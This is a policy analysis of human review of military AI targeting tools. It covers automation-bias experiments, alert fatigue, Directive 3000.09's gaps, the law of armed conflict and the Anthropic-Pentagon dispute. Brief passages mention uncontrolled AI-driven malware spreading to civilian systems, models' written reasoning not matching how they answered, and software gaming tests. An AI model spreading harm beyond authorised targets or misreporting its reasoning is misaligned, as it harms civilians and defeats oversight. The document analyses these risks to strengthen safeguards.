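Dividing a day's minutes by its number of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target if staff prepared the targets before the war. They may have done so for many of the targets struck on the first day in Iran. Investigators would need to know the time spent on each target before the war and again just before the strike, because even a careful review can go out of date. This estimate works better for targets that software and analysts find during the fighting.

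### Alerts that people learn to ignore

Reviewers may ignore a system that has raised too many false alarms, or make the opposite mistake and accept wrong output from a system that is usually right. The first mistake, known as alert fatigue, can begin as a sensible response. Suppose only one in 100 alerts of a certain type is genuine and each takes five minutes to check. An analyst who ignores 100 of them saves more than eight hours and is right 99 times, but misses the one real attack.

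Hospitals have the same problem. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid, and others in which false alarms slowed nurses' responses to real emergencies.

In Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), computer security teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day and being unable to deal with 67 percent of them, or about 3,000. Analysts each spent 2.7 hours a day sorting alerts. A team of ten would therefore have just over a minute for each alert it handled, or 22 seconds each if it tried to handle them all.

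Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, commissioned the survey from the firm Sapio Research. Sapio questioned 2,000 analysts at civilian organisations with more than 1,000 employees in March and April 2023. Vectra has an interest in showing that existing tools are failing, and the figures are the analysts' own estimates rather than counts from their systems. More than 90 percent of the analysts rated most of the existing tools effective.

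The report is also inconsistent about the 67 percent. Its summary lists them as "ignored", while the main text describes them as alerts that analysts were "unable to deal with". These are different problems, since ignoring alerts because earlier ones were false is alert fatigue, while running out of time is overload. Analysts also put the share of false positives at 83 percent, although nobody can know whether an alert was false without examining it. If the figure were right and the team skipped alerts at random, it would miss about 510 worthwhile alerts a day. Experienced analysts probably choose better than chance, but the survey doesn't show how much better.

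Techzine reports that, in the vendor's later survey, the average number of daily alerts fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, but the hours spent sorting them did not fall. Teams still left 63 percent of alerts unaddressed. According to Vectra AI (2026), 76 percent of the 1,450 people surveyed said that AI assistants or agents handled more than a tenth of their workload, but this had not yet measurably improved their speed of response. These surveys are weak evidence about military networks, where the tools, rules and attackers differ. An armed force could easily collect better figures from its own logs.

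### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission).

Reliable software can make these errors more likely, because people have little reason to keep looking for the software's rare mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

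As a result, improving the software may not reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers who are alert catch 80 percent of the errors, so 20 get through. Developers then cut the errors to 30, but the reviewers relax and catch only 30 percent, so 21 get through. The rates are invented, but they show why testing the software alone can't predict how well it and its reviewers will perform together.

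Reviewers may also get little credit for staying alert. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, 1,000 strike recommendations include 10 errors. Suppose a careful reviewer catches eight of them but also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the correct recommendations, or about 20. Most of the reviewer's objections are then mistaken, and a commander in a hurry may see the reviewer as a nuisance. Yet stopping eight strikes on the wrong people could be well worth delaying 20 lawful ones.

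Rejecting a system's correct output can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and acted on a wrong classification. Simply telling crews to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in only one of these cases.

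### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use AI advice in a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

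People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge of and experience with AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge become overconfident.

Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong later changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right.

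The advice was sometimes right, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and the rates measure reliance on advice more than automation bias. The study also didn't assign people different levels of AI knowledge, so something else about the most knowledgeable participants could explain their lower rate.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias more directly, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

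| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is more useful because it excludes rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The likely ranges are wide, at 4 to 12 percent for cadets and 15 to 21 percent for the public, but they don't overlap.

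Training is one possible explanation. Cadets learn about military decisions and AI, and they expect to use such tools in their careers. But they also chose a military career, passed a selective admission process and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove training made the difference. An academy could find out by giving the training to a randomly chosen half of a class before the test and to the other half afterwards.

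The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled as thoroughly tested as for one labelled as still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the label is true, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The result therefore also suggests that a supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could mislead cadets.

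The study also reports that participants showed "algorithm aversion", meaning that they rejected correct AI advice, in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups. This count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so otherwise both groups would have had to reject roughly 90 percent of the correct advice.

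The experiment probably doesn't capture automation bias at its strongest. Each person had only ten rounds, too few to form the habit of trusting a system that has been right for months. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

### Serving soldiers and senior officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a close replica of an AI targeting tool on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Most warnings about automation bias describe the opposite problem, in which people trust the algorithm too much.

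Shereshevsky (2026) describes experiments he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

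The result is valuable because the participants had military experience and the tool resembled a real one. But even if they approved software recommendations less often than human ones, they may still have trusted both too much. If participants approved 70 percent of bad recommendations from officers and 60 percent of bad ones from software, they would be averse to the algorithm but still approve far too many strikes. To measure excessive trust, researchers need cases where they know the recommendation is wrong.

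The findings also seem to conflict with the accounts of officers who described approving Lavender's targets in seconds. People may behave more carefully in a study than in the first weeks of a war. Or the officers may have been following policy, since they said the military let them adopt the lists without examining them. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame senior leaders, rather than an individual's bias, when soldiers follow procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Training the reviewers wouldn't fix such a policy.

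Senior American officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine hypothetical uses of AI in a large war, with features such as precision and human control varied at random. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Less trusted version | More trusted version |
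|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with a human: 0.68 |
| Oversight | None: about 0.09 lower than with international rules | International rules: 0.67 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with average trust falling to 0.47 when the imagined toll was highest. These answers show what officers say they value, which is useful for designing tools and rules, but they don't measure automation bias. An officer who rates autonomous systems poorly in a survey may still approve a recommendation at three in the morning with 40 more waiting. Officers taking the survey also knew how precise each system was, while users in war may have only the supplier's claim.

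### A submarine that estimates its crew's workload

Software could in principle adjust the number of alerts to what a crew can handle, as Conklin and colleagues propose for the cyber defence of submarines. In their scenario, a fire control technician who already tracks nearby vessels and helps plan weapon use also watches a display for a network of nearly 1,000 devices. The display lists warnings of a serious intrusion alongside alerts about outdated printer software and faults that no one can repair at sea, so the technician learns to ignore it.

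Most systems select which alerts to show based on the risk and the software's confidence. The proposal adds an estimate of the crew's mental workload, based on data the submarine already records, so nobody has to wear a sensor.

| Signal | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Deep | Surfaced for communications, or in dock | Periscope depth, or travelling on the surface |
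| Contacts (other vessels being tracked) | Fewer than 5 | 5 to 15 | More than 15 |
| Manoeuvres in the past hour | – | – | Three or more |
| Emergencies | – | – | A torpedo in the water, or a person overboard |

The software keeps this estimate separate from cyber exposure, the chance that current outside connections let in an attack, because a single combined score would hide which of the two is high. During a routine communications session, the crew may have little to do while exposure is high, so the software should show more alerts. While the crew evades a torpedo with no outside connection, workload is high but exposure is low, so a printer warning can wait. If both are high, whether to show an alert depends on how important it is and whether the crew can pass it to experts on shore.

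All this is an untested hypothesis, and Conklin and colleagues have published no trial with crews. They say the rules still need calibration and that their central claim, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, could be false. The basic rules may also fail in some cases. Fifteen fishing boats on steady courses may be easier to track than three warships, and a deep submarine's crew may be working hard on something the rules don't cover.

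The exposure estimate could also miss malware that an intruder planted in port and set to act weeks later, when the submarine is deep and disconnected. If low exposure makes the software hide more alerts, it may hide the signs of that attack. An opponent who knew the rules might also use decoys to raise the number of contacts and keep the crew from seeing warnings.

The navy could test the idea fairly cheaply in a simulator. Crews would face the same planted intrusions under two systems, one based only on the risk of each alert and one that also factored in the crew's workload. Evaluators would compare how many intrusions each crew caught, how quickly, and whether the extra alerts disrupted other work. If estimating workload did not improve the results, the navy could use the simpler system.

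### Fewer alerts and better evidence

Removing useless alerts is the most obvious remedy for alert fatigue. The easiest to remove are those that nobody on duty can act on, such as a fault that only a dockyard can repair, which can go on a maintenance list instead. Vectra's surveys suggest that modest cuts don't help much, since the average number of alerts fell by 22 percent in a year without saving time. Deeper cuts require a higher threshold, which hides more real attacks, and an intruder who learns that a certain type of alert never appears can imitate the activity that would trigger it.

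A second remedy is to show people the evidence before the recommendation, so that they form their own view first. The Israeli experiments offer some support for showing more information, which closed the gap between participants' trust in people and in software. According to the abstract, explanations also made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But closing the gap meant participants approved more of the software's recommendations relative to those of human officers, which is an improvement only if they approved the right ones.

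Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs get people to verify a result independently, and that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. A language model's account of its reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence, because it often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. A reviewer checking a possible missile launcher would do better to see the image first without a box or label.

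In Horowitz and Kahn's experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer, so forming a view first doesn't guarantee a correct decision. No participants saw the advice first, so the experiments didn't measure how much the order helped. Forming a view first also takes time. If it added five minutes to each of 1,000 decisions, that would be 83 more hours of work, so a staff could reserve the method for decisions that might kill someone.

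### Checking what the software hides

If software handles most items by itself, someone has to find out what it gets wrong. Conklin and colleagues want the software to keep every alert it hides, so that inspectors can later review those decisions for errors. They also want it to send the operator a random sample of the items it would normally handle alone, which helps keep the operator in practice.

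Auditing hidden alerts can take a lot of time. If software hides 3,000 alerts a day, three of them genuine, an inspector who examines 100 at random would find one genuine alert every ten days on average. At five minutes per alert, the work would take more than eight hours a day, or over 80 hours for each genuine alert found. Taking part of the sample from alerts just below the threshold would probably find more, but some of it should stay random, since the software may wrongly score a whole class of attack far below the threshold.

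Forced reviews would be more informative if they included planted errors, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 68 and 99 percent, so a commander needs more than one day's results. Planted errors would also make the system seem less consistently reliable, which should keep people more alert, according to Lyell and Coiera's finding. But reviewers lose time on false cases, and a fake target must never reach a real weapon. There is no published trial of either measure on a submarine.

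### Training and practice without the tool

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that training and certification, along with well-designed interfaces, can partly counter automation bias. The West Point results fit that view, but in the nine-country results, people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice more than complete beginners did. A two-hour introduction that mostly shows the software succeeding might therefore make cautious soldiers overconfident. Trainees should see many wrong outputs from the tool they will use, including plausible ones, and find out afterwards which they missed. This takes instructors' time, and the examples need replacing whenever the software changes.

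Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to spot errors. An analyst who stops searching images by hand may become worse at recognising a disguised launcher, just as Patriot officers had become worse at tracking aircraft before the 2003 war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who delegated more thinking to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. This is a correlation, and people who already disliked critical thinking may have used the tools more. It isn't yet clear how quickly military analysts lose particular skills.

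Regular practice without the tool would help answer that question and preserve the skills. A staff that worked without it one day a month would give up about 5 percent of its working time. If evaluators recorded speed and errors each time, they could see whether performance was falling and adjust the schedule.

But skill alone won't make up for a failed system if the staff has shrunk. A team of 20 that relies on Maven Smart System to do the work of a far larger one can't do all of that work without it. Before cutting the staff, commanders need to decide which tasks they would drop if the system failed, and then rehearse with the number of people they would have.

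## Approval, testing and legal responsibility

Commanders can plant errors to test reviewers, hold practice days without the software and give staff enough time to check its output, but they can also skip these steps unless a rule requires them. The best-known American rule on military autonomy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover most software that finds targets, drafts plans or works inside networks. The law of armed conflict applies to every strike, whatever tools the staff used, but it sets few specific requirements for software.

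### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012. Under the 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase still lacks a clear definition.

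The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials check that the design allows for human judgement, that testers have accounted for enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the policy doesn't require a human in the loop and never uses that phrase.

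| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to jam | Yes, if it counts as a weapon system | No, if its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
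| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| AI agent that disables an enemy's servers | No | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets for an officer | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

The directive covers non-kinetic force, which works without physical impact, so its rules on testing, training and legal review apply to jamming weapons. But an autonomous jammer is exempt from the senior review if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment rather than people. This exemption depends on the kind of force used, regardless of its possible consequences. A jammer that misidentifies an airport's radar as military applies no lethal force, but it could contribute to a crash.

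The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. The Army could therefore field agents like those planned under ECHOTRIBBLE without approval under the directive, however little supervision they had. Other Pentagon rules and the law of armed conflict would still apply.

Outsiders know little about how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon has remained largely silent about which weapons it reviews. The directive binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

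### Why targeting software can avoid the review

Suppose a program identifies vehicles and ranks them as possible targets. If developers install it in a rocket launcher, the directive applies, because the functions it lists for semi-autonomous weapons include identifying targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritizing them. The launcher and its software then need realistic tests, a display that trained operators can understand and a legal review.

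The same program could also run on a server at headquarters and send its list to an officer, who picks a target and orders the launcher to fire. The launcher still has to meet the directive's rules, but the Pentagon can treat the server as a non-weapon system, which the directive exempts, even though the program would make the same mistakes in either place.

A lawyer could argue that the directive already covers some targeting software, because it takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes equipment related to a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes removing the doubt by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs munitions. But the proposed definition still requires that the system act without further human intervention. Maven Smart System waits for a person to approve a strike, so it would count as semi-autonomous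 at most. In that case, it would need weapon-style testing but not senior review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead propose that the directive explicitly cover decision support. Each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force would have one accountable person in the chain of command. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process.

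The Pentagon has had a chance to make such a change. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No updated version appears to be public, and Oliverio was still citing the 2023 text on 16 September. Small Wars Journal suggested in June that the revision might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy, which would widen the gap for jammers.

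The memorandum also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days. These orders concern AI in general, so they could apply to decision-support systems such as Maven even if the revised directive does not. Their effect will depend on whether the methods test an entire targeting staff at work or only the software.

### A wrong recommendation under the law of armed conflict

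Most of the detailed rules on choosing targets appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though US officials accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Suppose a program identifies a warehouse as a rocket store, with a confidence score of 92 percent, and recommends it as a target. The evidence is a six-month-old image and two reports from the same informant. An analyst approves the target after a minute, and a commander orders a strike. The strike kills 12 workers from an aid organisation that had moved into the warehouse two months earlier.

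| Duty | What it requires | What investigators would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military | Was there time to get a new image? |
| Precautions | Choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian | Could the force have struck when the building was empty? |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | What harm could the commander reasonably have expected? |
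| Command responsibility | Prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that a superior knew or should have known about | Did superiors know that staff were approving targets unchecked? |
| Legal review | Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful | Did lawyers examine the software before anyone used it? |

Much of this case depends on what counts as "feasible". If crews were about to fire rockets from the warehouse at a town, there might have been time for only a minute of checking. If the warehouse had been on a target list for three weeks, the commander would struggle to explain why nobody spent ten minutes looking at a recent image. The 92 percent score doesn't fulfil the duty, especially if the program reached it by counting one informant twice.

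The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, however many people die. Software makes it harder to judge what is reasonable. A commander who relied on a tool that had passed realistic tests and displayed a recent image would have a fair defence, and a much stronger one than a commander who knew that the database was full of old entries. Test results and warnings therefore matter legally, because they help to establish what a commander should have known. The same questions apply to the outdated record behind the strike on the school in Minab.

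Convicting an individual would be harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness. In the warehouse case, the analyst trusted a score, a database manager failed to update an entry, and a developer didn't remove duplicate reports. Each may have been careless without committing a crime. Command responsibility may not apply either, because it makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, and here there may be none. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack and could owe compensation.

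If one named person were accountable, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest, investigators would at least know whom to question first. But holding that officer accountable would be unfair if they had one minute to decide and could not see that the two reports shared a source. The rule would work better if the accountable person also had the authority to stop the strike and access to the underlying evidence.

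Legal review takes place before anyone uses a system. Article 36 of the protocol requires it for new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is any of these. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat such software as a means or method and make the review mandatory. Reviewers could not have known about the aid workers, who arrived later, but they could have made approval conditional on a display that shows the age of each image.

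### A cyber operation that spreads

The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by the Dutch officers and academics Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, describes a harder case. Two allied states, A and B, release the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and exploits targets without human intervention and disables several military systems. The effects then reach civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population.

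State A considers the operation an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence. State B disagrees because nothing exploded and no machine was physically damaged. Governments have long disagreed about whether loss of function counts as damage and whether data counts as an object. State A believes that the duties of verification and proportionality and the detailed precautions apply. State B accepts only a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

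Even State A would struggle to carry out its duties. A server has no visible sign of who uses it, and the same machine may carry both military orders and hospital records. The treaty assigns the precautions to the people who plan or decide on an attack. People usually take part in planning, but Pouw and Pijpers argue that human oversight weakens once the software chooses targets and moves by itself.

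One answer is for planners to do the legal work before release, by estimating which civilian systems the malware might reach and building in limits on its spread. If they can't limit its effects at all, the protocol forbids the attack as indiscriminate. If they reasonably expected the malware to affect ten computers and it reached ten million because of an unforeseeable fault, they might not have broken the law. But they would have a poor defence if they had never tested how it spreads.

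Pouw and Pijpers attribute only part of this to AI. The treaty's terms are deliberately abstract and were already hard to apply to cyberspace before machine learning. AI adds speed and scale, and it complicates legal review because software that adapts may behave differently after lawyers have approved it. Most offensive cyber operations probably take place outside armed conflict, where human rights law and other peacetime rules apply instead.

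### American oversight in 2025 and 2026

Over these two years, Pentagon policy moved towards faster adoption, while outside critics asked for more evidence that the software works. The Government Accountability Office criticised the management of the plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, saying it lacked a framework. This affects safety too, because if the Pentagon hasn't defined what the connected system should achieve, testers have no agreed number of wrong targets that would count as failure.

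Oliverio writes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for redesigning military work around current AI. According to Liang, Pete Hegseth also ordered on 9 January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

In March the Pentagon chose its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to oversee Maven. The same office issues guidance under Directive 3000.09 on how to test AI in weapons. Putting expertise in one place has advantages, but an office responsible for Maven's success may be slow to publicise its failures, which makes independent testing more important. The Pentagon's independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports.

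The June memorandum replaced a Biden-era one on AI in national security. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use and requires AI to be reliable and controllable. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's civil-liberties language as lip service. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including when it starts with a targeting recommendation. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also pointed out that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, giving an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded software.

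On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which holds hearings in the House of Representatives but doesn't write laws, took evidence on military AI. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person deciding often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA argued that this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone used real judgement before a strike.

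Joseph Chapa, the former officer who called for systems that people can audit, added that statistical software can give a very different answer after a small change in its input, so a commander can't assume that a tool that worked yesterday will work on a slightly different case today. The hearing produced arguments but no new measurements of how long reviewers take or how often they are wrong.

Congress has also begun to write some of these demands into law. The defence act for fiscal 2026 set up a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing before that framework is ready. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed text on 10 June. As Liang describes it, the bill would:

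- require supervision by human operators and a means of stopping the system
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- make the Pentagon assess whether AI use erodes essential military skills

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, mainly requiring it to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive. Liang called the Senate text's final passage uncertain. The text's effect on decision support would also depend on how the final law defines the systems it covers. A record of target selection would be much less useful if the law required it for a drone but not for the software an officer used to decide where to send the drone.

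### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A supplier can also try to limit what the Pentagon does with its software. Anthropic, whose Claude models provided language functions in Maven Smart System, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Its terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused two days later, according to a court opinion recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

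On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

There are serious arguments for and against letting developers restrict military use of their models. Elected officials and the chain of command, rather than companies, answer for military operations, and units can't plan around a tool that its maker might restrict during a war. The June memorandum turned this concern into policy by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. But a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and it has reason to prevent uses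 for which the model isn't reliable, particularly those the law does not yet address.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, and the results differ. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded that Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

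On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, leaving the exclusion in force. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The industry association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

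The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon settles less about decision support than its prominence suggests. Neither of Anthropic's two exclusions would have stopped Claude from recommending targets in Iran, because a system that waits for an officer's approval isn't a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's alternative, allowing any lawful use, restricts such recommendations only as far as the law does, and the United States has no public standard specifically for them.

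The government's lawyers told Judge Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They offered this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the models that replace Claude are just as large and hard to inspect. The argument is therefore equally a reason to test every language model in a targeting system more thoroughly.

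### Tests, logs and incident reports

Directive 3000.09 provides a good basis for testing, although it applies only to weapons. It requires testing under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts. Testing Maven to the same standard would include outdated records, duplicate reports, decoys and broken data links. It would measure the final decisions of tired staff as well as the software's output.

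The directive also requires new tests when a weapon's software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. This is demanding for language models because suppliers replace them often and the June memorandum tells agencies to adopt the newest ones quickly. An update might, for example, double a program's error rate from 2 to 4 percent. If testers run each version on 100 different cases, the worse version will make no more errors than the better one about a quarter of the time, by chance. With 1,000 cases each, this would happen about once in 200 tests.

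Preparing a thousand cases with known answers takes a lot of work, but a computer can run them overnight. Testers can also give both versions the same cases and study only those where the answers differ. They need to keep the cases secret from the developers and add new ones as the war changes, or the program may improve on the test without improving in the field. Software that learns in use needs tests of its learning process too.

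After a mistake, investigators need to reconstruct what the user saw. The database alone may not show this, because staff may have corrected the entry since. A useful log would preserve the screen's contents at the moment of approval, including the order of the options, the age of each report and any warnings. It would also record the software version, the original sources, and how long the user had each item open. Investigators of the warehouse strike could then tell whether the analyst ignored a warning about the old image or the screen never displayed one.

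Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This could reveal an obvious mistake, but such accounts are too unreliable to replace a record of the inputs. Logs also create risks, because they hold secrets that an enemy would like to steal, and officers may write less candidly if they expect a prosecutor to read every note. Restricting access to the logs would help with both problems, provided investigators from outside the unit can still read them.

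Logs would also have shown what part AI played in the strikes of February 2024, which US Central Command said it did not know.

Incident reports help to find faults that appear in several units. One staff may dismiss a duplicated report as bad luck, but ten similar incident reports point to a flaw in the software. Near misses matter most because they are more common than disasters and people can discuss them more freely. The Senate's proposed repository would include them. It would also need to record the number of uses, because a count of incidents means little without it. Five errors in 50 recommendations would be alarming, but five in 50,000 could mean either that the software is excellent or that the staff rarely reports its mistakes. Comparing the reports with a random sample of logs would help to show which explanation is right.

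### What the international talks cover

Governments discuss military AI in several forums, which differ in their subject and in whether they could produce binding rules.

| Forum | Subject | Does it cover decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain | Military uses of AI in general | Yes | Not binding |
| REAIM summits on responsible military AI | Principles for developing, testing and using military AI | Yes | Voluntary |
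| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and engage targets without further human action | Only where the software forms part of such a weapon | Could lead to a binding treaty |

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. The resolution therefore directly addressed imagery analysis, planning and cyber operations, but it set no standards for them. The assembly has passed separate resolutions on autonomous weapons.

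The Netherlands and South Korea also started the REAIM summits, which bring together governments, companies and researchers. The first took place in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024, where about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action". Support fell at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles. The United States and China did not. The principles include human responsibility, testing and training, largely what critics want for decision support, but no one checks whether signatories follow them.

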